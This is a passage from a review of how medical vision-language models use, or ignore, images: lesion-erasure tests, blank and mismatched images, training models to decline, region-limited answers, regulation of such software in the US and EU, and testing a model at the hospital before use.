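MedScope-4B might still have learned to recognize the traces LaMa leaves at the site of a lesion. To check, the researchers varied how much of the lesion they erased and tested a model from the first training stage on 143 lesions it had found in the original images. The model denied 4.2% of them after an edit elsewhere in the image, 19.6% after half of the lesion was erased and 86.7% after all of it was. When the researchers pasted the lesion's pixels back into the fully erased image, the model denied only 7.0%. A model that responded only to traces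 of editing should have kept denying the lesion, because the border of the filled area was still there.

The training images need control edits too. A model trained on erasures without them denied 43.2% of intact lesions after a TELEA edit elsewhere in the image. Adding control edits reduced this to 16.0%. The researchers tried seventeen other designs, and none met its target. One, based on an idea from *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, trained the model to change its answer when a similar lesion-free image replaced the original, but this made no clear difference.

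### Unedited images and unfamiliar collections

Hospitals do not use inpainted images, so the researchers also tested the models on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. Each pair came from one video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. They computed a similar gap by taking the share of polyp-free frames in which a model denied seeing a polyp and subtracting the share of polyp frames in which it did so. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as the untrained Qwen3.5-4B. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466, Claude Opus 5.5 0.447 and GPT-6 Astra 0.320.

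A further experiment compared the two kinds of training images directly, using models from the first training stage.

| Training images | ESG on edited images | Gap on unedited colonoscopy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images only | 0.735 | 0.223 |
| Unedited colonoscopy frames only | 0.260 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

Each kind of training improved performance on its own kind of test and did little for the other. A high ESG on edited images is therefore weak evidence that a model will tell real images with a lesion from real images without one. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that an erased image discourages the model from guessing from context but gives it no new example of what a lesion looks like.

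After seeing these results, the researchers trained a variant, MedScope-4B-N, with unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays added to the training data. On 116 pairs from a hospital whose images were not used in training, its gap was 0.612, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B. That was also higher than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.466) and GPT-6 Astra (0.302), but the lead over Gemini 4 Argon (0.526) could be due to chance. MedScope-4B-N correctly denied a polyp on more of the polyp-free frames than Gemini 4 Argon (99.1% vs. 81.0%) but found fewer of the polyps (62.1% vs. 71.6%).

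MedScope-4B also missed many more lesions on unfamiliar data. On four new datasets held out until its training was fixed, it reported 8.3% of the erased lesions but was right on only 47.6% of the lesion images, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its ESG was 0.393, slightly below Gemini's 0.435.

The worst failure was on pneumothorax. MedScope-4B answered "absent" on all 48 pneumothorax films in those datasets and on another 100 from new patients. Its first training stage included only four pneumothorax images, and "absent" was the correct answer to 80% of the training questions that named the condition. The model had apparently learned to answer "absent" whenever a question mentioned pneumothorax. Its rate of reporting erased lesions on these films was 0%, the best possible score, but its ESG was also 0.

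Adding X-rays of 150 patients with pneumothorax and 150 without it to every training stage raised the number found to 53 of 100. MedScope-4B-N, which was also trained on these X-rays, found 54, and two repeats of its training from different random starting points found 75 and 70. The repeats also reported pneumothorax more often after erasure, at 59% and 43% compared with 25%. It is unclear whether this is a fault, because radiologists recognize a pneumothorax by a thin line at the edge of the lung and the absence of lung markings beyond it, and filling in the outlined area may not remove those signs.

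## Absent anatomy, wrong images and answers beyond the request

Erasing a lesion leaves the organ in view. Researchers have also given models no image, a blank image or an unrelated one to test whether the models point out that the subject of the question isn't shown.

### Questions without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 medical, scientific and everyday categories without attaching the images. They called a response a mirage if it described the missing image without expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions common in benchmark testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

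The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a nonexistent brain MRI, chest X-ray, electrocardiogram (ECG), pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. It often answered "normal", but it named a disease more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's skin photograph failed to upload, the model could therefore tell them they have cancer.

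Without images, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. A text-only control with such a prompt can therefore underestimate how accurately a model can answer from the question alone.

A blank placeholder is a slightly different test because the model still receives an image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) used placeholders with the 60 Italian examination questions mentioned earlier, which were chosen because they seemed to require the image. Each model answered every question ten times.

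| Model | Accuracy with the real image | Accuracy with a blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

The paper interprets GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest evidence of reliance on the image, but GPT-4o lost most of those points by refusing to answer, which counted as an error. Refusing was often right, so the accuracy scores favor models that invented findings. A refusal is also weak evidence of how well a model uses a real image. In one example, GPT-4o declined to interpret a blank endoscopy image. In another, it correctly diagnosed a skin growth from the detailed description in the question, which would have been reasonable if it had said it was relying on the text.

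In their later study of disputed answers, Felizzi and colleagues explicitly allowed the main model to abstain. It pointed out the blank image on 35 questions but still gave a confident answer to 29 of them, so detecting a missing image evidently does not always lead it to decline to answer. It abstained on only four questions in one run and six in another, and it abandoned every abstention when the researchers disputed it.

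The questions are part of the explanation, since only four of the 60 were ones the model got right with the image and wrong without it. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Polish specialist examinations, where models gained more from the question text than from the image.

Instructions that clearly allow a model to stop instead of answering seem to help. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, the instructions listed "not the anatomy asked about" among the reasons to request a better image, and all nine commercial models requested one when given a gray image.

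One of the nine, GPT-6 Sol, did much worse on a text-only test without such a warning. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), it chose the option "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of 162 unanswerable questions. A hundred of the questions were about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev, the model the paper evaluates, chose "I don't know" for ten of these and a specific medical answer for 52. In earlier work the paper cites, GPT-4o recognized about 50% of unanswerable questions when warned that some might be unanswerable, up from 3.7% without the warning.

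### The wrong kind of image

With an unrelated image, the model has to recognize what the image shows and compare that with the question. An early test, *MedVH* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), used 500 multiple-choice questions, mainly about chest X-rays, and replaced each image with an X-ray of another organ or a different type of medical image. The correct choice was "This is not a suitable question for the image." GPT-4V chose it 97.8% of the time, CheXagent 15.4%, LLaVA-Med 11.0% and LLaVA 1.4%.

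With the right images, the order was different. CheXagent scored 41.0% and GPT-4V 24.4%, so CheXagent was the best at reading chest films but poor at noticing when an image was not one. Changing the wording of the option to "None of the above" lowered GPT-4V's score. It raised LLaVA's, because LLaVA tends to choose that phrase anyway.

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, ran a newer version with CT, MRI, chest X-rays, ECGs and pathology slides. It has 250 questions of each of four kinds: ordinary questions, questions paired with the wrong type of image, questions that assume something false, and questions that state a false claim outright. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten models.

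| Model | Ordinary question | Wrong type of image | False assumption | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2% | 52.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The best models almost always detected the wrong type of image, but none of the ten resisted more than 38.0% of the false claims. The last two columns may matter more for a clinician who asks about one region. "How large is the consolidation in the left lower lobe?" assumes that the lobe contains a consolidation, which is false if a surgeon has removed the lobe. Checking the image type would not reveal the error, because the image is still a chest X-ray. The models that Mayer and colleagues tested had the right type of scan when they reported two kidneys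 in patients with one fused kidney.

*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example of a question that contains a false assumption and is paired with an unrelated image. Asked "what are these opacities anterior to the right kidney?", the open model Aya-Vision-32B answered that they appeared to be calcifications. The model also classified the image as related to the question, so asking it to check its own input would not have helped. The paper's detector also uses other signals, including how well the image and question match, and it replaced the answer with a statement that the model could not answer from that image.

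### A photograph of a cat

In the chest X-ray audit, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch by replacing every film with the same photograph of a cat and repeating the 1,852 questions about findings. Gemma-4 declined to answer 1,599 of them, in 1,562 cases because "there is no chest". LLaVA-Med kept all of its correct answers because it answers yes to every question, and Mistral kept 87.1%. When Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 answered, they always said no.

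Scoring by accuracy would not expose these misleading answers, because "no" matches the correct answer for every patient without the finding.

Gemma-4 declined all 1,852 questions when the film was removed, but only 840 when it was replaced with random noise. The vision-only reference, which cannot decline, reported the finding in 84.0% of the cat displays.

None of these tests covers the most plausible mix-up in a hospital, where the model receives another patient's chest film. The question "Is there consolidation?" still applies to that film, so a model could answer it correctly but for the wrong patient. Software has to catch this by comparing patient records before the image reaches the model.

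### Rewarding the right answer

Training can make a model more accurate but less responsive to the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on medical text and the other on medical images with questions. Each version answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four sets, once with the right image, once with a gray image and once with a random image from the same set. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that changed when the random image replaced the right one.

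Training on images and questions raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% but lowered image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%. The version trained on text alone had 56.2% accuracy and 50.0% image sensitivity.

Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that 60.2% of the image-trained model's answers ignore the image entirely. If a question asks whether the heart is enlarged and neither patient has an enlarged heart, the answer should stay the same. The paper's other figures also make the loss of sensitivity to the image look smaller. Switching to the random image turned right answers into wrong ones in 26.8% of cases before training and 23.2% after. It turned wrong answers into right ones in 14.0% of cases before training and 13.3% after. Changes from one wrong answer to another fell from 7.4% to 3.3%. This last drop accounts for about half of the lost sensitivity and may not be a real loss.

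The 3.6-point fall in the first group is more worrying, because the correct image had helped the model get those answers right. The change is modest on 400 questions, but accuracy rose at the same time, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

*When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, Cohere Labs Community's summary of the paper, describes giving both trained versions a chest X-ray and asking, "Is the liver normal?" The image-trained version declined to answer. The text-trained version noted that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, then called the liver normal anyway. The image-trained version gave the better answer here despite its lower image sensitivity score, which is another reason not to treat that score as a measure of safe behavior.

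### Teaching a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training doesn't produce refusals. They start from the usual training penalty, −log p, and calculate how much a model loses by ignoring the image:

average extra penalty = H(answer given the question) − H(answer given the question and the image)

The entropy H is the average penalty that remains for the best possible predictor. If 90% of the answers to a question are yes and the image always settles the matter, a model that ignores the image has an average penalty about 0.33 higher per question than one that uses it perfectly. If the answers are evenly split, the difference is 0.69. Training therefore does less to make a model use the image when answers are predictable. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never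 penalizes a model for answering a question about one.

Their remedy, TIDE, adds such images to training. The first stage trains the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. In the second stage, each question appears with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The model learns to answer when it is given the right image and decline when it is given any of the others.

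The researchers used 3,000 questions from ten areas, including chest X-rays, pathology and ordinary documents, and tested ten base models on 1,000 new questions. The models gave unsupported answers for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 3% to 18% afterwards. Training on general refusals without the altered images did not have this effect.

Blank images no longer caused any unsupported answers, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the expected type. Human judges found those cases harder too, with two annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank images.

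The downside was that valid images were also refused. In four training runs of one model that differed only in their random starting point, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A clinician who got a refusal for one in four valid images would probably stop taking refusals seriously. Because the rate varies so much between runs, a hospital would need to measure refusals on both valid and invalid images for the exact version it plans to use.

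### Answers that leave the request

Even when the image shows the requested region, a model's answer can go beyond it. No published study appears to test directly whether VLMs follow instructions such as "describe only the lungs" or "do not comment on the bones", so the closest evidence comes from studies with other aims.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied systems in which several AI agents play medical specialists and discuss a case. An automated auditor checked 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure. It found that 4.59% of cases fell into a category that combines ignoring required input, such as the image, with drifting away from the question. The share due to drift alone is unknown. An agent that answered a question about the lungs and then added a remark about the ribs would probably not count as a failure.

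Training on radiology reports may encourage such additions. Developers often pair each report with a fixed instruction such as "Describe this medical scan". Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following*, warn that a model trained this way may produce the same report-like text whatever the user asks. To preserve the model's existing ability to follow instructions, they replace the fixed instruction with learned vectors during training and discard the vectors afterwards. Their main results are for multiple-choice questions, which don't show whether free-text answers stay within a requested region.

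In an example from *UniBiomed* (2025), the request is to describe the region of interest on a chest X-ray, but the answer describes the lungs, heart and diaphragm before the air in the marked region. *UniBiomed* scores such descriptions by their overlap with reference texts. If the reference also describes the whole film first, the extra sentences raise the score.

Naming the relevant areas may help keep a report within scope. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave their model a CT scan with and without the reason for the examination and a list of areas to focus on. With this context, the report covered the lungs, the fluid around the lungs and heart, and the liver, as the radiologist's report had. Without it, the model added an enlarged spleen, bone lesions and a diagnosis of heart failure, among other things. This is one illustrative case, and the instruction told the model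 what to focus on but did not forbid it from reporting anything else.

A direct test would need a control for findings the model can't detect. If a model leaves out a rib fracture after being told to "describe only the lungs", it may have followed the instruction or it may have missed the fracture. A tester could first ask for a full description and keep only the films on which the model mentions the fracture. If the model mentioned 100 fractures in full descriptions and 30 of those under the restricted instruction, it would have followed the restriction 70% of the time.

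### Why a correct format is not enough

Yuan and colleagues also built MedIF-Bench, a test of whether models follow medical instructions. It uses pattern-matching software to check only whether the reply has the required format. The two versions of ClinFusion scored 98.1% and 98.9%, GPT-5.2 96.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 86.5% and MedGemma-1.5-4B 27.4%.

Software can check a reply's format from the text alone, but checking whether an answer follows the marked region also requires the image. In the chest X-ray audit, LLaVA-Med had a near-perfect record for format, with usable answers to 2,513 of 2,548 questions, but every answer was "yes". MedGemma-1.5-4B did badly on MedIF-Bench, yet it was one of the two models in the audit whose answers depended most on the marked region. A model's format score therefore doesn't reliably show whether it uses the region.

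Models sometimes fail to answer in the requested format, especially when it involves location. *U2-BENCH* (Le, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 7,241 ultrasound cases and at first asked for coordinates in the location tasks. Many models failed to give valid ones, so the researchers asked them to choose from nine positions instead, such as "upper left" or "center". This made the replies easier to score, but a correct choice shows only that the model found roughly the right ninth of the image.

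Instructions can also limit the type of statement a model may make. *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) scores models on whether they only explain a report and refuse requests for treatment advice. A model loses credit if it partly answers such a request before refusing. Judges could check region limits the same way, by marking each sentence as inside or outside the request, which pattern matching can't do.

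### Dangerous findings outside the request

A model that follows region and scope limits exactly could harm a patient. Suppose a clinician asks about consolidation in the left lower lobe, and the film shows a clear lobe but a pneumothorax on the right. Radiologists call an unexpected discovery like this an incidental finding, and they would have to report it whatever the clinician had asked.

Under a strict limit, the model answers "No consolidation in the left lower lobe" and stops. The answer is correct and easy to check, but the clinician may assume that the rest of the film is normal. Restrictions may also suppress more than their wording requires. *Checkup2Action* (2026) tested a system that turns images of health check-up reports into advice for patients and was instructed not to give definite diagnoses or recommend treatment. Removing those instructions raised the share of reference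 problems the system covered from 52.7% to 82.5%, but the system also overstated diagnoses more often. The instructions limited the kind of statement, not the region, so the size of the effect may differ for a request about one lobe.

A full read would mention the pneumothorax, but it would also include any false alarms about other findings. If a model checked for ten other findings and wrongly reported each on 5% of healthy films, and the errors were independent, about 40% of those films would get at least one false report. The clinician would also have to search a longer report for the answer they asked for.

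The third option is to answer within the limit and, if the model detects something dangerous elsewhere, add a separate note such as "Outside the requested region: possible right pneumothorax, needs urgent review." This seems the best of the three, provided the note covers only a short, agreed list of urgent findings. Otherwise it becomes a full read of the film. The clinician also needs to know that the absence of a note doesn't mean the rest of the film is normal.

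Testers have to score the note separately from the answer. Yuan and colleagues' report score counts any finding that the radiologist's report doesn't mention as an error, because the report alone can't establish whether the finding is real. Developers who used such a score to choose between models would favor those that leave out incidental findings. For the combined approach, a tester could use pairs of films that both show a clear left lower lobe, with a right pneumothorax on only one of them. The note should appear only for the film with the pneumothorax, and the answer about the lobe should be no for both. If the answer changes to yes on that film, the pneumothorax on the right has affected the answer about the left lung.

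## What regulators ask about location and intended use

Whether a model should mention a pneumothorax outside the requested lobe is partly a legal question, because a company may sell medical software only for the uses it has declared. This declaration, called the intended use in US law and the intended purpose in EU law, usually specifies the body part, the type of image, the patients, the findings and who will read the output. If a company declares that its product marks lung nodules on adults' frontal chest X-rays for radiologists, it may not market the product for finding nodules on CT, spotting fractures or advising patients.

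### A list of findings and an open question box

Older detection software fits this system well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on computer-assisted detection (CADe), *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), describes such software as a scheme for detecting one type of abnormality, or several such schemes running in parallel. Its examples include polyps on CT scans of the colon and brain lesions on head MRI. Companies can later add indications. In January 2026, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that the FDA had cleared an expanded version of BriefCase, Aidoc's CT triage system, with 11 new indications.

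A VLM with a text box has no such list. The eight chest regions and 22 findings in HEAL-MedVQA and its Vietnamese films already give 176 possible questions. Testing each question on 50 films where the answer is yes and 50 where it is no would take 17,600 answers, although one film can serve for many questions. Rewordings would multiply that number, and a user could still upload an X-ray of another body part, such as a knee. A developer could replace the text box with two menus, one for the finding and one for the region. This would make the product less flexible but allow the developer to test every question it accepts.

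Intended use also helps determine whether the rules apply. A general chatbot may fall outside them if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even if clinicians upload medical images to it. The same model would be a medical device if it were sold for reading those images.

### What the FDA asks for

Most radiology software reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For detection software classified as "medical image analyzers", the company must also show that clinicians perform better with the product than without it. The test must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases. These requirements are binding, but the FDA's guidance on how to meet them, first issued in 2012 and last revised in September 2022, is advisory.

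The FDA recommends a study design in which several clinicians read the same images with and without the software's marks. If the marks are available throughout the reading, the two sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that the clinicians don't remember the cases. The FDA also asks for results by type, size and location of lesion, which could show, for example, that a product does poorly at the base of the lungs. Companies may add difficult cases, but the FDA advises against choosing them based on how the software performed.

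This design measures whether the marks help clinicians. Conventional detection software doesn't receive requests, so the design doesn't test whether software follows them. A VLM could improve clinicians' reading of whole films and still give the same answer when the question changes from the left lower lobe to the right lower lobe. Testing for this would take an extra step, such as changing the region in the question or moving the box.

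In January 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes one commentator, Lotter, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI because software that analyzes images directly is still a regulated device. The update may create an opening for software that summarizes findings a radiologist has already made. A language model that condenses a radiologist's note about the left lower lobe might therefore be exempt from device regulation, while a VLM that analyzes an image of the lobe would still be regulated.

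The FDA has also issued general guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, guidance from December 2024 lets companies get planned algorithm updates approved in advance, and a draft from January 2025 covers the whole life of a device. Advance approval is meant for changes within the existing intended use, so a company couldn't use it to turn a nodule detector into a system that answers any question.

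### Credit for a mark in the wrong lung

An ordinary ROC curve plots sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, against the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake. It uses one score per patient and does not account for where the software located the problem. Suppose ten patients have chest films and five of them have a single nodule. The software gives each film a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marks the most suspicious spot.

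| Patient | Nodule | Score | Software's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right lung | 90 | On the nodule |
| B | Left lung | 80 | In the right lung |
| C | Left lung | 70 | On the nodule |
| D | Right lung | 60 | In the left lung |
| E | Right lung | 40 | On the nodule |
| F | None | 50 | In the left lung |
| G, H, I, J | None | 30, 20, 10, 5 | Various places |

The AUC compares each of the five patients who have a nodule with each of the five who don't, which makes 25 pairs. Patients A to D rank above all five patients without nodules, which gives 20 correct pairs, and E ranks above four of the five, which adds four more. The AUC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, even though the software marked the wrong lung in B and D.

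Localization ROC (LROC) counts a pair only if the mark is also on the nodule. A and C then contribute five pairs each, E contributes four, and B and D contribute none, so the area under the curve is 14/25, or 0.56. This is well above guessing, because random marks would rarely hit a nodule and would score near zero. An ordinary AUC of 0.56 would be close to guessing, which scores about 0.5 on that measure.

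Free-response ROC (FROC) allows any number of marks per film and plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per film. If the software shows only marks with a score above 45, five remain. Two are on nodules, so the software has found 40% of the nodules. The other three are false marks, an average of 0.3 per film over ten films. Ignoring location, the same threshold gives a sensitivity of 80%, because four of the five patients with nodules have a score above 45.

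The FDA recommends an ROC measure as part of the main analysis and lists LROC, FROC and localization accuracy among the options. The choice depends on the intended use. This seems to allow a company to report an ordinary AUC as its main result, so a hospital should check which measure a published figure uses.

### How close is close enough

The FDA asks the company to describe its scoring rule and settle on it before the study begins, but doesn't set the distance or overlap that makes a mark correct. The guidance lists several possible rules for comparing clinicians' marks with the reference. A company can measure how much the two areas overlap, check whether the center of the mark lies inside the lesion, check whether the center of the lesion lies inside the mark, or have other readers judge the match.

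These rules can give different results for the same mark. Suppose a nodule fills a box of 40 by 40 pixels, and a clinician draws a box of 100 by 100 pixels whose center is 40 pixels to the right of the nodule's center. The boxes share an area of 30 by 40, or 1,200 pixels, and together cover 10,400, so the IoU is about 0.12. The clinician's box fails at the usual threshold of 0.5. It also fails if its center has to be inside the nodule, but it passes if the nodule's center only has to be inside the box. Under that last rule, a box around the entire lung would count as correct for every nodule in it.

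Free-text reports need a separate rule for scoring location. If a VLM writes "nodule in the left lung", a tester can check the side but not the lobe. CheXbert's score, like the ordinary AUC, ignores the side, so a report can be scored as correct even if it puts the nodule in the wrong lung.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

In the EU, a VLM sold for diagnosis would have to comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation requires most diagnostic software to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organization that certifies products. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need such an assessment.

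The EU AI Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and accuracy, among others, don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed their start to August 2, 2028. The earlier date was August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Developers will have to state which accuracy measures they used, but the Act doesn't require a location-sensitive one. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify which duties it will limit because the medical device rules already give equal protection.

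A system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Developers replace VLMs often, so whether the duties reach these systems will depend largely on whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change.

Medical devices may leave this part of the AI Act, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to another section of the Act's annex. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if a further Commission act required it. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the wider reform on December 3, 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's text.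 The reform is not yet law, and a progress report by the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gives early 2027 as Parliament's target for a vote on its position.

The industry group MedTech Europe sees the reform as a chance to address concerns left over from July, when the EU kept parallel requirements instead of the single compliance route that Parliament had supported. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks, so they also have a commercial interest.

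Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, argued that the choice of section doesn't change what developers must achieve, because the AI requirements would otherwise have moved into the device rules. That is true only if lawmakers or the Commission add the requirements to those rules. None of these positions concerns location, so whether anyone tests a region constraint in Europe will depend mainly on what the manufacturer claims and what evidence the notified body demands.

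### The closest authorized products

As of December 5, 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorized any VLM that answers open questions about radiology images or drafts full reports from them. This is harder to establish for the EU, where many separate notified bodies issue the certificates.

The closest cleared product is probably DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes it as CADe software that detects and localizes suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) mentions nodules, pneumothorax and abnormalities of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs.

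Using a foundation model doesn't widen a product's intended use. A clearance for detection software doesn't cover writing a report or answering a clinician's question, even if the underlying model could do both. The word "localizes" describes what the product shows without specifying how that was tested. A hospital can look for the scoring rule in the summary that the FDA publishes for most 510(k) clearances.

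Several report-drafting systems have an FDA breakthrough designation, which gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in its review but does not permit it to sell the system. The first in radiology was reportedly Cognita CXR, a VLM for chest X-rays. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reports an 18% improvement in reading efficiency, based on preliminary data. Aidoc received the designation for First Read, which produces preliminary report text from chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, says it is planned to cover more than 100 findings.

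In late November, Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting software had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. Its release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the product is for investigational use only and that a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. In a pilot study, showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49%. In an internal test on 14 urgent or otherwise important findings, the drafts included, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed.

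If a radiologist missed 20 abnormalities, the draft would include about 13 of them. But a draft that listed every possible disease would include all 20, so the figure means little without the number of false findings. Neither result shows whether the drafts put findings on the correct side. According to the same release, only 16% of devices with a breakthrough designation have received marketing authorization.

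### One finding at a time or a broader route

Report drafting doesn't fit the older model of approval well. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) explains that earlier software highlighted a spot for a radiologist to write up, while the new systems process the whole image and draft many of its findings. Supporters of a broader route argue that piecemeal authorization keeps useful products from patients. An "innovation gap" between the United States and Europe limits the use of AI in hospitals, according to a petition to the FDA dated October 21, 2025, and described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The petition is about radiology AI in general rather than open-ended VLMs.

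The gap is partly in coverage, since AI products sold in Europe and Asia address more findings, though having more products on sale doesn't mean they are better tested. The current system also hasn't kept the number of US products small. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, there were 331 authorizations of AI devices in 2025 alone, and radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 since 1995. The system mainly burdens companies that want one product to cover a hundred findings.

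The argument for authorizing models one task at a time is that their performance varies between tasks. A general authorization based on MedScope-4B's overall score in the erasure test, for example, would have covered pneumothorax, which the model later failed to detect. Alfattni (2026) argues in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of 111 publications, that developers must demonstrate the value of combining images with other data for the specific task and clinical setting. Alfattni adds that models that write free text need checks for factual errors, omissions and grounding as well as the usual accuracy tests.

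Regulators could combine the two approaches by authorizing a VLM for a stated list of findings and regions in one application. The company would report location-sensitive scores for each finding and show that answers change correctly when the region in the question changes. This would still be a large study, but much of it could use the same films. Hospitals would also need to test the model on their own images. The software would have to decline questions outside the list, and the company would have to test those refusals, because a written exclusion does little to protect patients if the model answers anyway.

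## Testing a model at the hospital before use

A company's test results come from its own set of images, but each hospital has its own scanners, patients and ways of phrasing a request, so radiology societies ask hospitals to do some testing themselves. Brady and colleagues wrote guidance on this for five societies, including the European Society of Radiology. They warn that error rates in practice "may differ substantially" from reported ones, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Key Takeaways from Multiple Radiology Societies on AI Assessment and Integration*. Scanners, imaging protocols, patient demographics and disease prevalence can all affect the error rate.

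Prevalence alone can change how useful a model is. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumothoraxes and wrongly reports one on 5% of films without one. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, the model raises 90 true alarms and 45 false ones. If only 10 of 1,000 have one, it raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has added a calculator to its online catalog of AI products that makes this kind of prediction from a hospital's own prevalence.

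Published scores can also be too high because the same patients appear in training and test data. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, reviewed 32 studies and could not tell in 18 of them whether images from the same patient had been used for both training and testing. Testing on a hospital's recent, unpublished images largely avoids this problem.

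### From archived images to live use

The 2026 *Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, issued by ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, covers the whole process. Under it, a governance group that includes at least one physician oversees each model. Before testing, the practice agrees on measures and pass marks adapted to its patients and types of examination. Local experts then run the model on local data, either in a "sandbox" with no connection to patient care or with a few clinicians before everyone else gets access. ACR recommends extra oversight for models that the FDA does not regulate, including VLMs.

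Each practice chooses its own measures, so a hospital could follow every step without asking a model about two regions of the same film. ACR also runs a recognition program, ARCH-AI. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, hospitals earn recognition by attesting that they have procedures for testing and monitoring. Recognition is therefore not evidence that a particular model performed well.

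After sandbox testing and before live use, a hospital can run the model silently, so that it processes new images as they arrive but clinicians don't see the output. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) did this at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals near Chicago, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. Their model drafted X-ray reports, and a second program searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention.

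In under three months, the system screened 97,651 radiographs and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's report. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent alert. Six other flagged cases turned out not to meet the criteria, because details such as the patient's location in the hospital had reached the record late. A test on archived images would probably have missed this fault, since archived records are already complete.

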